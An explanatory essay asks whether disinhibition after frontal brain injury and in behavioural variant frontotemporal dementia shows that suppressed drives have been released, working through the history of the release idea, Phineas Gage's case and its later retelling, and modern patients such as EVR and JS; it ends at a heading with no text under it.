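# Disinhibition after frontal brain damage and dementia as evidence of drives held in check

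## What does it mean to say that brain damage releases a drive?

In neurology, disinhibition is socially inappropriate, impulsive or careless behaviour that departs from how the person used to act. It can follow an injury to the front of the brain, and it is one of the main signs of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes that begins with changes in conduct and personality. An imagined patient, based on many real ones, might do things they would have avoided some years earlier, such as stopping strangers in a shop to ask about their private lives, commenting on a guest's weight, eating from other people's plates, pocketing sweets without paying, swearing at a bus driver and making a sexual advance to a neighbour.

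One reading of such a change, called the release hypothesis, is that the person already had the drive, the healthy brain actively suppressed it, and the damage removed that suppression. A drive here is a lasting disposition that moves a person to seek something, such as food, sex or dominance, without prompting.

Calling behaviour "disinhibition" does not establish that brain damage has released a drive, even though the word implies that an inhibition has gone. In *What Do We Mean by Behavioral Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia?*, Magrath Guimet, Miller and colleagues (2021) point out that neurologists have no single accepted definition, and that the conduct can come from several kinds of cognitive deficit besides a loss of inhibition. The diagnostic criteria for bvFTD describe what an observer would see: socially inappropriate behaviour, loss of manners, and impulsive or careless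 actions. Clinicians must still judge whether the conduct is new for this person and whether it would look odd to people of the same background. For example, greeting a near-stranger with a kiss is ordinary in much of Latin America but may seem highly inappropriate in Britain or the United States.

Four brain regions come up repeatedly in this research. The orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, helps a person value outcomes and change behaviour when those outcomes change. It overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which contributes to emotion and choice. The lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side, is heavily involved in selecting one response over another and keeping to a task. The anterior temporal lobes, lower down at the sides of the head, support knowledge of what words, objects, people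 and social acts mean. Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024), in *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, assign the control of social behaviour to the frontal regions and social knowledge to the anterior temporal lobes. Frontotemporal dementia tends to shrink several of these regions together, so it is hard to tell from the disease alone which of them produced a given change.

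### Where the release idea came from

Inhibition had a precise meaning in physiology before people applied the term to social behavior. In his Nobel lecture, *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, the English physiologist Charles Sherrington (1932) recalled the discovery of a nerve that, when stimulated, stopped its muscle from contracting. Physiologists found this so strange that they took ten years to believe it. In 1848 the Webers accepted the observation and declared that the vagus nerve inhibits the heart.

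The idea of inhibition was extended from the heart to the brain through the study of movement. Magrath Guimet and colleagues trace the inhibitory model of conduct to the mid-nineteenth-century finding that the motor cortex restrains spinal reflexes, the circuits in the spinal cord that turn a stimulus such as a tap on a tendon directly into a movement. In 1881 the neurologist David Ferrier exhibited a monkey at a medical congress in London. Eight months earlier he had destroyed most of the motor area on the left side of its brain. The monkey could no longer grasp with its right hand, and its right leg was almost helpless, though it still felt the lightest touch on the paralysed limbs. The tendon reflexes in those limbs had become exaggerated. This is a very clear case of release, because the operation had not touched the reflex circuits in the cord, and they now reacted more strongly because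 the cortex had stopped restraining them.

Ferrier also removed the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes in front of the motor areas, from other monkeys. He inferred from the changes in their behaviour that this region inhibits conduct in general. The changes were much less dramatic than this inference suggests, and a casual observer would have noticed little wrong with the animals. Ferrier thought they had lost the faculty of attentive and intelligent observation, which is a loss of attention rather than an obvious outbreak of appetite.

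Another London neurologist, John Hughlings Jackson, turned release into a general theory, above all in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System*, which the *British Medical Journal* printed in 1884. According to *An introduction to the life and work of John Hughlings Jackson*, he saw the nervous system as a hierarchy of three evolutionary levels and disease as evolution in reverse, or "dissolution". Each new level adds something and restrains what was there before. In a passage from his *Selected Writings* reproduced on the website AZ Quotes, Jackson wrote that the higher arrangements "keep down those lower, just as a government evolved out of a nation controls" and directs that nation.

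When a high level is damaged, the patient therefore loses what that level did, which Jackson called a negative symptom, and the level below becomes more active because nothing restrains it, which he called a positive symptom. Ferrier's monkey had one of each, paralysis and exaggerated reflexes. Pearce, in *Positive and negative cerebral symptoms*, credits the physician John Russell Reynolds with setting out the distinction before Jackson, in 1861. Reynolds counted paralysis, loss of sensation and coma as negative symptoms, and jerking, hallucinations and delusions as positive ones. Both men held that the lesion does not directly cause the symptoms a doctor observes. Jackson stressed this point, arguing that disease produced only the loss and that an insane patient's extravagant conduct came from healthy tissue still working underneath.

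In Jackson's neurology, excessive behaviour could arise either because a healthy part of the nervous system was released from restraint or because a diseased part fired too strongly. His 1887 *Remarks on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* begins with an example of the second, the severe epileptic fit, in which a discharge starting in the highest centres produces crude effects in all parts of the body.

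In the 1920s, the American physiologists Walter Cannon and Philip Bard carried out the best-known experiments on released emotion, studying cats after removing the cerebral cortex. On slight provocation the animals snarled, arched their backs, lashed their tails and put out their claws, with their hair on end and their blood pressure raised. Their attacks were poorly aimed and usually died down soon after the provocation stopped. Cannon called the display "sham rage" because there was reason to doubt that a cat without a cortex felt anger. Bard also cut the brain at successive levels. The full display survived as long as the rear part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, was still joined to the brainstem, and it disappeared when the cut removed that part too.

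These cats are good evidence that the cortex restrains something. But the surgery released a ready-made pattern of action that any cat possesses, which is weak evidence of a lasting wish to attack somebody. Later work on the frontal lobes has a similar limit. Stanley and Jaynes (1949), in *The Function of the Frontal Cortex*, counted eight types of behaviour change in monkeys after surgeons had removed the frontal cortex on both sides, and interpreted all eight as effects of losing what they called "act-inhibition". An animal that can no longer withhold acts will do more of whatever it is ready to do at that moment, but this doesn't show that it was straining to do those things before the surgery.

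The idea that brain damage releases a drive drew support from the case of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose conduct changed after an iron bar passed through his skull in 1848.

### The inference and its weak step

Applied to a patient, the reasoning behind the release hypothesis runs as follows.

1. After the damage, the person does things that they did not do before.
2. Damage only removes. It takes away brain tissue and puts nothing in. (This is the step that can fail.)
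3. So the source of the new conduct was already there before the damage.
4. Since the conduct did not appear earlier, something was holding its source back, and the damage removed it.

Step 2 is roughly true of tissue, since a wound or a degenerative disease leaves less working brain than before. But the argument holds only if the remaining brain keeps working as it did, which is not guaranteed. Circuits that have lost an input can settle into a new pattern of activity, and scarred tissue can set off seizures. If a region receives altered signals about food or people, the person's preferences may change. In each case, the loss of tissue has created a new source of behaviour.

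Another of Ferrier's monkeys shows a further gap between steps 3 and 4. Ferrier had destroyed the lower end of its temporal lobe on both sides. Afterwards it contentedly ate raisins smeared with aloes, a very bitter drug, while its companion threw such raisins down as soon as it smelt them. Six weeks after the operation, it showed no sign of disgust at a pinch of aloes in its mouth, though the same amount made its companion retch. The monkey had presumably liked raisins before, so step 3 holds in a sense, but nobody would say that it had been holding back a wish for aloes. Ferrier concluded that it had lost much of its smell and taste. The operation had removed a reason to refuse the raisins, but the monkey's behaviour looked the same as that of a greedy animal freed from restraint.

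### Four explanations

The same ambiguity affects the human cases, and there are at least four ways to explain them.

The lost-brakes account is the modern form of the release hypothesis. It holds that the person has lost inhibitory control, the ability to stop or withhold a response that is ready. Magrath Guimet and colleagues connect this ability to two brain networks. One, which links the lateral frontal and parietal cortex, seems to select and start the restraint. The other, which includes parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex deeper in the brain, maintains it for as long as the task lasts. On this account, a person might fail to hold back a remark at all, or might hold it back for a minute and then blurt it out.

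If a drive grew stronger, it would produce much the same behavior even with the brakes intact. Magrath Guimet and colleagues call this possibility "excess gas", meaning that the structures that generate an impulse have become overactive. What the drive is directed at could also change. Rouse and colleagues mention a recent suggestion that patients whose disease is worst in the right temporal lobe come to take less pleasure in other people and more in inanimate things. Such a change would not require patients to have had a hidden preference for things over people before they became ill.

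Losing social knowledge is a different sort of failure, in which the person no longer understands the situation or what the act means. Rouse and colleagues give the example of a grandparent who hugs a crying child. The adult has to recognise the child, understand the tears and know what grandparents do. If that knowledge wears away, the adult may fail to comfort the grandchild, or may hug a stranger's child. In hugging the stranger's child, the adult misdirects an affection that was already there and was not being suppressed.

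The clinical evidence for this explanation comes mainly from semantic dementia, a related disease centred on the front of the temporal lobes that destroys knowledge of what words, objects, people and social acts mean. Large studies find changes in behaviour about as often in semantic dementia as in bvFTD. Older support comes from monkeys that stopped fearing guards and predators after the researchers Klüver and Bucy removed both anterior temporal lobes. The surgery might have released boldness, but the monkeys also could not tell food from inedible objects by sight and no longer recognised other monkeys' calls, so it is at least as likely that they did not know what they were approaching. The human evidence is harder to interpret because the shrinkage in semantic dementia often extends into the orbitofrontal cortex, which may account for some of the odd conduct.

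The remaining possible explanation is faulty valuation of consequences, in which the person knows the rule and could stop, but the likely result of breaking it doesn't matter to them. Such a patient could state the rule against discussing a stranger's divorce and then immediately break it. Magrath Guimet and colleagues describe a "salience network", with hubs in the front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, that detects what matters to the individual at the moment. When it works badly, the person may miss signals of punishment, such as a frown or a sudden silence, that would stop most people.

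More than one of these explanations can be true, and researchers do not always separate them. Rouse and colleagues place "social control" in the frontal lobes and use the term to cover inhibition, evaluation and decision-making, so it includes both lost inhibition and faulty valuation. Evidence of orbitofrontal damage will not show which of the two explains a patient's behavior. How the patient behaves throughout the day, and how they behaved before the damage, may be more informative.

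| Explanation | Earlier signs of the wish? | Which behaviours appear? | Apathy as well? | Sought out or triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost brakes | Yes, for example lapses when drunk, tired or unobserved | Whatever the person used to hold back, probably of several kinds | Not expected | Sought out if a drive was pressing; triggered if the brakes only withheld ready responses |
| Strengthened drive | None needed | One appetite far more than the others, such as food | Possible towards everything else | Sought out |
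| Lost social knowledge | None needed | Breaches of convention and misread people, alongside trouble with the meaning of words, objects or faces | Possible, if people and activities lose their meaning | Mostly triggered by a situation the person misreads |
| Faulty valuation | None needed | Careless or risky acts, repeated despite bad results | Expected, since little seems worth the effort | Mostly triggered by whatever reward is near |

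These are tendencies, and any one explanation could be stretched to fit most patients. Apathy is perhaps the hardest symptom to explain with the release hypothesis. Magrath Guimet and colleagues list it beside disinhibition among the characteristic changes of bvFTD, and the two often overlap. Losing restraint should not by itself make a patient apathetic. But a spreading disease can damage restraint and motivation at once, so the combination is evidence that lost restraint isn't the whole explanation, though it may still be part of it. A small, stable injury allows a cleaner test of the hypothesis.

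Earlier signs of the wish are hard to interpret because many people who carry a gene mutation for frontotemporal degeneration have psychiatric symptoms years before they meet the criteria for bvFTD. A theft or an affair ten years before the diagnosis might reflect a suppressed wish, or it might be an early effect of the disease.

Different patients may also need different explanations. Magrath Guimet and colleagues describe a study in which Paholpak and colleagues used a behaviour rating scale to divide disinhibition into two types. Breaches of social norms and personal boundaries were associated with changes in the left temporal lobe, while a simple inability to refrain was associated more strongly with changes in the right orbitofrontal cortex. If this division holds up, disinhibition probably has no single cause.

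### Common appetites and particular wishes

Even if a patient's behaviour does result from lost inhibition, the phrase "drives held in check" could refer to two claims of very different strength. One is that people have appetites for food, sex and status, and that ordinary conduct depends on restraining them. The other is that this patient had a particular wish, such as to touch a certain neighbour, and had been hiding it.

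The general claim that people hold drives in check needs little evidence from neurology, because anyone who has waited hungry in a queue knows it is true. A patient's family or a court needs to know whether the patient already had the particular wish he now acts on, and the general claim is almost no evidence that he did. A patient who begins to swear has shown that he knew the words, as nearly every adult does. A patient who makes a sexual advance to his neighbour may have had only an ordinary sexual drive beforehand. A loss of inhibition would be enough to turn that drive into an advance on whoever was nearby, and so would a failure to understand what a neighbour is or to care how she will react.

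Jackson's theory influenced the release hypothesis, but it also suggests that brain damage is unlikely to uncover a specific wish. He described evolution as a passage "from the most general to the most special", and dissolution as the reverse, in which the most specialised functions are lost first. The more general functions remain and become more active. A wish concerning one neighbour is highly specialised, because it depends on recognising her, remembering her and imagining a future with her in it. On Jackson's scheme, such a wish should be among the first things lost when the highest centres are damaged.

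Some evidence could support the stronger claim. The man might seek out the same woman when she is nowhere in sight, and make plans to do so. He might have told a friend about the wish, or written it down, well before the illness could plausibly have begun. It would also help if patients with similar damage and opportunities left their neighbours alone. Without such evidence, the most his advance can show about his past is that he had a sexual drive.

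## What happened to Phineas Gage, and what can his case show?

On 13 September 1848 Phineas Gage, a twenty-five-year-old foreman, was blasting rock for a new railway near Cavendish, Vermont. He was packing gunpowder into a drilled hole with a tamping iron, a smooth rod 3 feet 7 inches long and 1¼ inches thick that weighed over 13 pounds and tapered to a point at one end. When he turned to look at his men, the iron struck a spark from the rock and the powder exploded. The rod entered his left cheek point first and passed behind his left eye and through the front of his brain. It came out of the top of his head and landed at least 20 yards away.

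Gage was speaking within minutes. He sat up in an ox cart for the ride to his hotel and climbed the stairs with a little help. The local doctor, John Harlow, explored the wound by pushing one forefinger down through the top of the head and the other up through the cheek. The wound became infected, and Gage became delirious and then barely spoke for days. His friends had a coffin ready by the time Harlow cut away the tissue growing out of the wound and drained a large abscess. Gage lost the sight of his left eye, but ten weeks after the accident he was well enough to go home to New Hampshire.

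### Who saw what, and when

Almost everything known about Gage's later conduct comes from Harlow, who published most of it twenty years after the accident. In *Phineas Gage*, the historian of psychology Malcolm Macmillan (2008) counts only four primary sources: two reports by Harlow, one by the Boston surgeon Henry Bigelow, and an entry in a museum catalogue. Harlow used fewer than 200 words to describe how Gage had changed.

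Harlow's first report, published in December 1848, contains only scattered remarks about Gage's mind. Gage was childish, and his friends could not keep him indoors. His memory was perfect, but he judged size and money badly and would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles. Harlow promised to describe Gage's "mental manifestations" later.

Bigelow brought Gage to Boston in the winter of 1849–50 and observed him for several weeks. In *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1850), he judged Gage "quite recovered in his faculties of body and mind", apart from blindness in one eye.

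The famous description of Gage appeared only in 1868, eight years after his death, in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, which completed Harlow's account of the case for the Massachusetts Medical Society. Gage's employers had refused to give him his old job back because his mind had changed so much, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". He was fitful and irreverent, and at times he swore grossly, which he had not done before. He showed little respect for his fellows and resented advice that conflicted with his wishes. He was obstinate, yet he kept making plans and dropping them.

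Harlow did not date this passage, but he wrote it in the present tense and placed it beside his account of Gage's visit in April 1849, so it probably describes Gage about seven months after the injury. One other doctor, Henry Trevitt, who had known Gage in Chile, commented on him while Gage was alive.

| Date of the observation | Observer | What he or she reported | First printed |
|---|---|---|---|
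| October–November 1848 | Harlow | Childish, capricious, obstinate, impatient of restraint | Partly 1848, partly 1868 |
| Probably about April 1849 | Harlow and Gage's former employers | Profane, disrespectful, always changing his plans | In full in 1868 |
| Winter of 1849–50 | Bigelow | Recovered in body and mind | 1850 |
| 1858–59 | Trevitt | In good health, with no mental impairment | 1860 |
| Early 1860, after seizures began | Gage's mother | Often changing jobs, never satisfied | 1868 |

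Harlow and Bigelow may both have been right about Gage. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, points out that Gage had been resting with his family for most of the year before he reached Boston and may have improved by then. Macmillan suspects that Bigelow meant only that Gage's muscles and senses worked normally.

Bigelow also had reasons to play down any change. Barker (1995), in *Phineas among the phrenologists*, traces Bigelow's opinion to lectures he had attended in Paris, where a physiologist taught that wounds to the cerebral hemispheres leave the intellect intact. Bigelow copied long stretches of Harlow's first report but left out Harlow's promise to describe Gage's mind. Bigelow's version prevailed for two decades, and doctors cited Gage as proof that a man could lose much of a frontal lobe and stay the same. Barker found 14 comments on the case in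 American medical journals before 1868. Eleven relied on Bigelow, and none of those mentioned any mental deficit.

### "Animal propensities"

In 1868 Harlow explained the change by writing that the balance between Gage's "intellectual faculties and animal propensities" seemed to be gone. This is an interpretation in the vocabulary of phrenology. Franz Joseph Gall, who founded phrenology in Vienna in the 1790s, divided the brain into 27 "organs", each responsible for one trait of character. His followers placed the intellectual faculties behind the forehead, the moral sentiments at the crown, and the animal propensities, such as combativeness and sexual love, low down at the sides and back. In a good character the higher organs governed the propensities. On this theory, an iron bar through the forehead and crown would destroy the higher organs and leave the propensities intact.

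Harlow's explanation was already a release theory, sixteen years before Hughlings Jackson's lectures on dissolution. Harlow had probably absorbed the idea early. Barker found that phrenology took up 60 per cent of the pages on the intellectual and moral faculties in the textbook by Harlow's physiology professor. He also found that Harlow seems to have helped organise a course of phrenological lectures in the early 1840s.

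Phrenologists had published a blunter version long before him. In 1851 the *American Phrenological Journal* reported that Gage had become so coarse that decent people could not bear his company. It said the iron had passed through the organs of Benevolence and Veneration, "giving the animal propensities absolute control in the character". Barker thinks a travelling phrenological lecturer, Nelson Sizer, got the facts from Harlow and supplied the explanation himself.

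The conduct that Harlow reported is fairly mild. Gage swore, showed little respect, took advice badly and could not keep to a plan. Harlow wrote that Gage had "the animal passions of a strong man" but did not mention any theft, sexual advance, fight or drinking bout.

Some of the traits Gage showed after his injury were not new. Harlow wrote in his notes for October 1848 that Gage's will was as indomitable as ever. In *A Descriptive Catalogue of the Warren Anatomical Museum* (1870), the Boston anatomist J. B. S. Jackson wrote that Gage was still obstinate, "as he always had been", but that he had never been profane before.

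The phrase "no longer Gage" is also easy to misread, because the change that struck his friends most may have been a loss of persistence. In Harlow's text, the phrase follows a sentence about Gage's earlier energy and persistence in carrying out his plans, and Harlow says that his mind had radically changed in this regard. Losing the ability to see a plan through is a negative symptom in Hughlings Jackson's sense, and it can be explained without assuming a drive that had been held in check.

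Neurologists nevertheless adopted Harlow's interpretation along with his observations. David Ferrier, whose experiments on monkeys had led him to link the prefrontal cortex with inhibition, wrote in 1876 that Gage had shown no very obvious loss of intellectual power. But after a Harvard physiologist sent him Harlow's 1868 paper, Ferrier made the case central to his 1878 lectures on the brain. The neurologist Oliver Sacks (1995) later described Gage's injury as "releasing something animal-like or childlike", which is close to Harlow's own wording. Harlow's description already assumed the release hypothesis, so Ferrier and Sacks could not use it as independent support for that hypothesis.

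### One frontal lobe or both?

Nobody examined Gage's brain after he died. His family had his skull dug up several years later and gave it to Harlow, and researchers have since had to infer the brain damage from the skull. They disagree about whether the iron damaged one frontal lobe or both. This matters because an intact right lobe could have taken over some of the left lobe's functions.

Harlow believed that the right side of Gage's brain was uninjured. Bigelow, who thought Gage had recovered completely, bored a hole through an ordinary skull along the presumed track of the iron bar and found that a third of the exit hole lay to the right of the midline. He concluded that the bar must have struck the right lobe too.

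Computer reconstructions began in 1982, when Rick and Ken Tyler took CT scans of the skull and concluded that most of the damage was on the left but the right side must also have been damaged. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and her colleagues measured Gage's skull, stretched a computer model of another person's skull until it matched the measurements, and fitted into it a brain of about the right size. In their simulation, the iron damaged both frontal lobes. Loring and Meador, summarising a reconstruction of this kind, list damage to the front of the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and to parts of the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Macmillan objects that Damasio's group portrayed Gage so that he matched a selection of their own modern patients.

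In 2004, Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos examined thin CT slices of Gage's skull and noticed that the hole in its base is narrower than the iron bar. To let the bar through, the skull must have hinged open along a fracture, and the soft tissues of the face must then have pulled it shut. Once they allowed for the hinge, the exit point moved to the left of the midline and the damage stayed within the left frontal lobe, much as Harlow had said. This is the best evidence on the bar's path because it comes from Gage's own skull and explains a feature that earlier models had missed.

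In 2012, John Van Horn and colleagues estimated how much the iron had damaged the wiring of Gage's brain. Jarrett (2012), in *Neuroscience still haunted by Phineas Gage*, explains that they scanned 110 right-handed men aged 25 to 36, averaged their brains and placed the average inside Ratiu's model of the skull. They estimated that the iron damaged 4 per cent of the cortex, all of it on the left, and 11 per cent of the white matter, the fibres that connect one region with another. One of the damaged bundles links the frontal lobes with regions involved in emotion. On this estimate, the right hemisphere would also have worked less well, because it had lost some of its connections. The study does little to confirm that the damage was only on the left, because the researchers used the skull model from Ratiu's team. Gage's wiring may also have differed from the average.

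These models also trace only the bar's path. As Macmillan notes, bleeding, bone splinters and infection would have destroyed more tissue, and nobody can say how much or where. The bar probably missed the right frontal lobe, but it is much less certain that the lobe was healthy afterwards.

### The coach driver

Gage lived for eleven and a half years after the accident. He exhibited himself and his iron in New England and New York, worked for about 18 months in a livery stable in New Hampshire, and then went to Chile with a man who was setting up a coach line. Harlow dated his departure to 1852, but an envelope that Gage apparently wrote on in August 1854 suggests he left later. He spent five to seven years there, until 1859, looking after horses and often driving a six-horse coach.

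Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena argue that Gage made a "social recovery". *Psychosocial Adaptation*, Macmillan's page for the University of Akron, sets out their evidence. An 1860 advertisement describes the run from Valparaíso to Santiago as a 110-mile, 13-hour journey starting at four in the morning. A driver would have had to see to the horses, load the luggage, collect fares and keep the passengers content, in a country whose language Gage did not know when he arrived. Lena also found a remark by Trevitt, who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859, that Gage was driving coaches there with "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

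Photographs of Gage also survive. For decades, Jack and Beverly Wilgus owned a portrait of an unknown man with one closed eye and a metal rod. They identified him as Gage in 2008 by matching his scars to a mask taken from Gage's face, and the writing on the rod to the inscription on the real iron. In the portrait, he looks well dressed and composed.

All of this is better than the evidence for his decline, but it is still weak. We can learn very little from a posed portrait about how a man speaks to his employer. Trevitt had not known Gage before the accident, he may not have meant "mental faculties" to include manners, and his remark survives only because another doctor wrote it down. An 1861 handbook for army surgeons uses the same words, so it probably copied Trevitt's testimony and isn't independent evidence.

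No passenger or employer in Chile is known to have left an account of Gage, so his behavior as a coach driver has to be inferred from what the job required. The job is strong evidence against the idea that he still could not stick to anything. It is weaker evidence about his swearing, since many reliable coach drivers may have sworn too.

Gage left Chile in poor health and joined his mother in California. His seizures began in February 1860, and after that he drifted from farm to farm, finding fault with each place. He died that May.

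### The textbook Gage

Many later writers have combined those last months with the months just after the injury and presented them as the rest of his life. In Macmillan's composite of modern accounts, Gage is a drunken, violent, boastful drifter with disturbed sexuality who exhibits himself at fairgrounds and dies penniless. The primary sources mention no violence, drunkenness or sexual misconduct.

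According to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage* (2015), University of Florida psychologist Richard Griggs checked 23 current introductory psychology textbooks and found that 21 covered the case. Only four mentioned Gage's years in Chile, and only three described his mental recovery. Fourteen described the first research that tried to locate the damage, but only four gave the 2004 result. One error was the claim that Gage lived for 20 years with the iron still in his head. Schleim interprets Griggs's findings more favorably, as showing that the books were generally accurate but that only about half covered Gage's later life and recovery.

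Accounts of Gage in research journals are no more reliable. Schleim examined 25 articles that discussed Gage and found that 13 attributed psychopath-like behaviour to him, such as lying or violence. Four mentioned his recovery. Only one considered a cause other than the brain damage, namely that people may have shunned him because of his disfigured face.

### Eadweard Muybridge

In a 2025 essay, Ben Platts-Mills, who had worked with survivors of brain injury, compared Gage with Eadweard Muybridge, famous for his photographs of galloping horses. Bunk's *How the 'Myth of Phineas Gage' Affects Brain Injury Survivors* reprints part of it. Muybridge injured his head in a coach accident in 1860. Friends thought him more eccentric afterwards, and he did his most inventive work in the following decades. In 1874 he also tracked down Harry Larkyns, his wife's lover, and shot him dead.

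Muybridge's case looks like a much better example of released aggression than anything in Harlow's paper. Decoherency (2025), a blog that reposted part of the essay, quotes a defence witness who said the killing would have greatly surprised him before the accident "but not much after it". Yet Muybridge rarely appears in the literature on the frontal lobes. Neatorama's *Science May Owe Phineas Gage an Apology* (2025) summarises the argument that his case is less clear-cut than Gage's because it is much better documented.

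The details make it hard to blame the injury. Muybridge was on trial for his life and his lawyers were pleading insanity, so the friends who testified for him had good reason to stress the accident. He went looking for Larkyns, freely admitted what he had done, and had a motive that people at the time found easy to understand. The jurors rejected the insanity plea but acquitted him, apparently because they thought a husband with an undamaged brain might have done the same. If only 200 words about Muybridge had survived, written by a doctor with an interest in phrenology, he might well have become the standard case of a man whose injury released his passions. Gage's life may have been just as hard to interpret.

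### Recovery and the lost brakes

If Gage did recover, that would be a problem for the simplest lost-brakes account. The tissue that the iron carried away did not grow back, so if his restraint had depended on that tissue alone, he should have remained as Harlow described him in 1849.

Someone who favours the release hypothesis can reply that Gage's drives were still there but something new held them back. His right frontal lobe may have learned to restrain them, or the restraint may have come from outside, through the timetable, the horses and the waiting passengers. Macmillan prefers an explanation of the second kind. He cites a woman with severe damage to both orbitofrontal regions who behaved without inhibition for ten years, until a man she lived with wrote out a fixed daily list of tasks for her. After two years of this routine she could look after herself, shop and keep house, though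 she remained childish and irritable.

But recovery fits other explanations equally well. A routine would also help a man whose main problem was that he could not keep to a plan, whether or not he had strong urges. And some of what Harlow saw may have had little to do with lost frontal tissue. By April 1849 Gage had survived a brain infection and a coma, lost an eye and been partly disfigured. His employers, who had once thought him their best foreman, had refused to take him back. Schleim suggests that this refusal may have provoked some of the insults and impulsive behaviour. Such effects could fade within a year or two, which would also explain why Bigelow saw so little wrong.

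Gage's case is evidence that a man can survive a massive frontal injury and that people who knew him well can find his character altered some months later. It cannot show that he had been holding anything back. The one clearly new behaviour was swearing. There is no record of whether he had ever been tempted to swear, or of how he behaved before the accident when he was drunk, tired or among friends. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten et al., 2015) notes that no detailed psychological assessment of Gage exists from any point in his life, so there is no way to tell whether he swore because he could not stop himself, no longer cared what people thought, or was simply angry.

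## What do injuries to the orbitofrontal cortex do to a person's conduct?

Unlike Gage, more recent patients have had brain scans and psychological tests. The best known is EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful 35-year-old accountant when his personality began to change. Doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he still had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes on both sides.

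*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that EVR went back to work after three months, then quit to invest in a building partnership with a former colleague who had lost his job. EVR lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him, usually because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and he moved in with his parents, remarried and divorced again. He then considered marrying a woman 14 years older than him, whom he hoped to persuade to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

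It is hard to name a drive that the operation could have released in EVR. His manners and temper remained normal. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He took far too long to buy even small items because he compared brands and prices at length, whereas someone who had only lost restraint would be expected to buy too quickly. He also refused to part with dead houseplants, five broken televisions or bags of empty juice cans.

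He also did well on tests. His verbal IQ was 120 and his memory score 140, where 100 is average, and one evaluator concluded that he had no neurological problem and needed psychotherapy. He answered moral questions sensibly. When a tester described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a man because the man had once been forced into cannibalism, EVR replied that a psychiatrist's job was to treat patients, whatever they had done. Eslinger and Damasio concluded that he could still recall normal patterns of social behaviour when asked, but that real situations did not bring them to mind. Of the four explanations, faulty valuation fits him best, since he could describe a prudent choice but did not make it.

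According to *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, the claim that such patients keep their social knowledge rests on single cases or very small samples. It may not hold for all of them.

### JS and other people's anger

EVR's case led Damasio to coin the term "acquired sociopathy", but the term suits JS much better, since EVR mostly harmed himself. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes JS as a 56-year-old electrical engineer who arrived at an emergency department in November 1996 with an injury to the right front of his head. A scan showed damage to the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and to the left temporal lobe, almost certainly including the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions.

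In a rehabilitation hospital, JS wounded a member of staff and often threw furniture at people. A small change of routine could provoke him. He once kept pushing a patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He never expressed regret about the nurses he hit, and explained that they had been too slow. A relative said that before the injury he had been quiet, rather withdrawn and never aggressive. His eating had not changed, and he showed no increased interest in sex.

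Blair and Cipolotti tested JS over one week in July 1997. They compared him with CLA, a patient who also did badly on tests of planning and control but behaved normally towards other people. They also tested ten prisoners, five of them psychopathic. In one task, JS looked at faces on a screen and named the emotion. In another, he heard short stories and said what the main character would feel. In a third, he judged whether each of a character's actions was socially appropriate.

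| Task | JS | CLA | Non-psychopathic prisoners (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising anger in faces | 9 | 15 | 15.2 |
| Recognising disgust in faces | 4 | 20 | 16.6 |
| Naming a character's happiness (out of 14) | 12 | 14 | 12.4 |
| Naming a character's anger (out of 10) | 0 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Naming a character's embarrassment (out of 20) | 0 | 9 | 12.6 |
| Judging that a forbidden act is not allowed (out of 18) | 18 | 17 | 17.6 |
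| Spotting inappropriate behaviour in stories (out of 11) | 1 | 11 | 8.5 |

JS could recognise famous people and judge strangers' ages from photographs, so he had no general trouble with faces. He also understood what characters in stories believed and intended. But he said that people in infuriating or embarrassing situations would feel nothing, or "confusion". His skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotion, barely changed when he saw an angry face but rose normally when he heard a loud clap or his own name.

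JS knew the formal rules. He judged all 18 forbidden acts to be wrong, from hitting someone to talking in class, and if anything he was too strict, because he rated the trivial ones almost as serious as the harmful ones. He had trouble with conduct that no rule covers. In one story, a man checks the nappy of a stranger's crying baby. Most people see at once that the mother will be annoyed, but JS could not work this out.

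Blair and Cipolotti propose that healthy people hold back from such acts because they expect others to be angry, and that JS either no longer formed that expectation or could no longer use it. They rejected the simpler explanation that he had lost the ability to inhibit himself. JS did fail one test of inhibition, in which he had to finish a sentence with an unrelated word. When the sentence described a captain who wanted to stay with the sinking ___, he could not stop himself from saying "ship". But he passed the Stroop test, another standard measure, and CLA failed both tests without being aggressive. Blair and Cipolotti add that saying JS had lost a special system for inhibiting aggression would only redescribe his symptoms.

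Their own theory still involves inhibition, since the expectation of anger suppresses the act. It differs from the release hypothesis mainly in what it assumes about the person before the injury. JS's violence usually followed some frustration, which everyone feels, so it can be explained without supposing that he had wanted to hit nurses for years. The comparison with CLA is useful but involves only two people, and the damage to JS's amygdala may explain some of his difficulty with emotions. JS also performed normally on a gambling task that other patients with ventromedial damage fail, so he and EVR may not have had the same underlying problem.

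### A tumour that grew back

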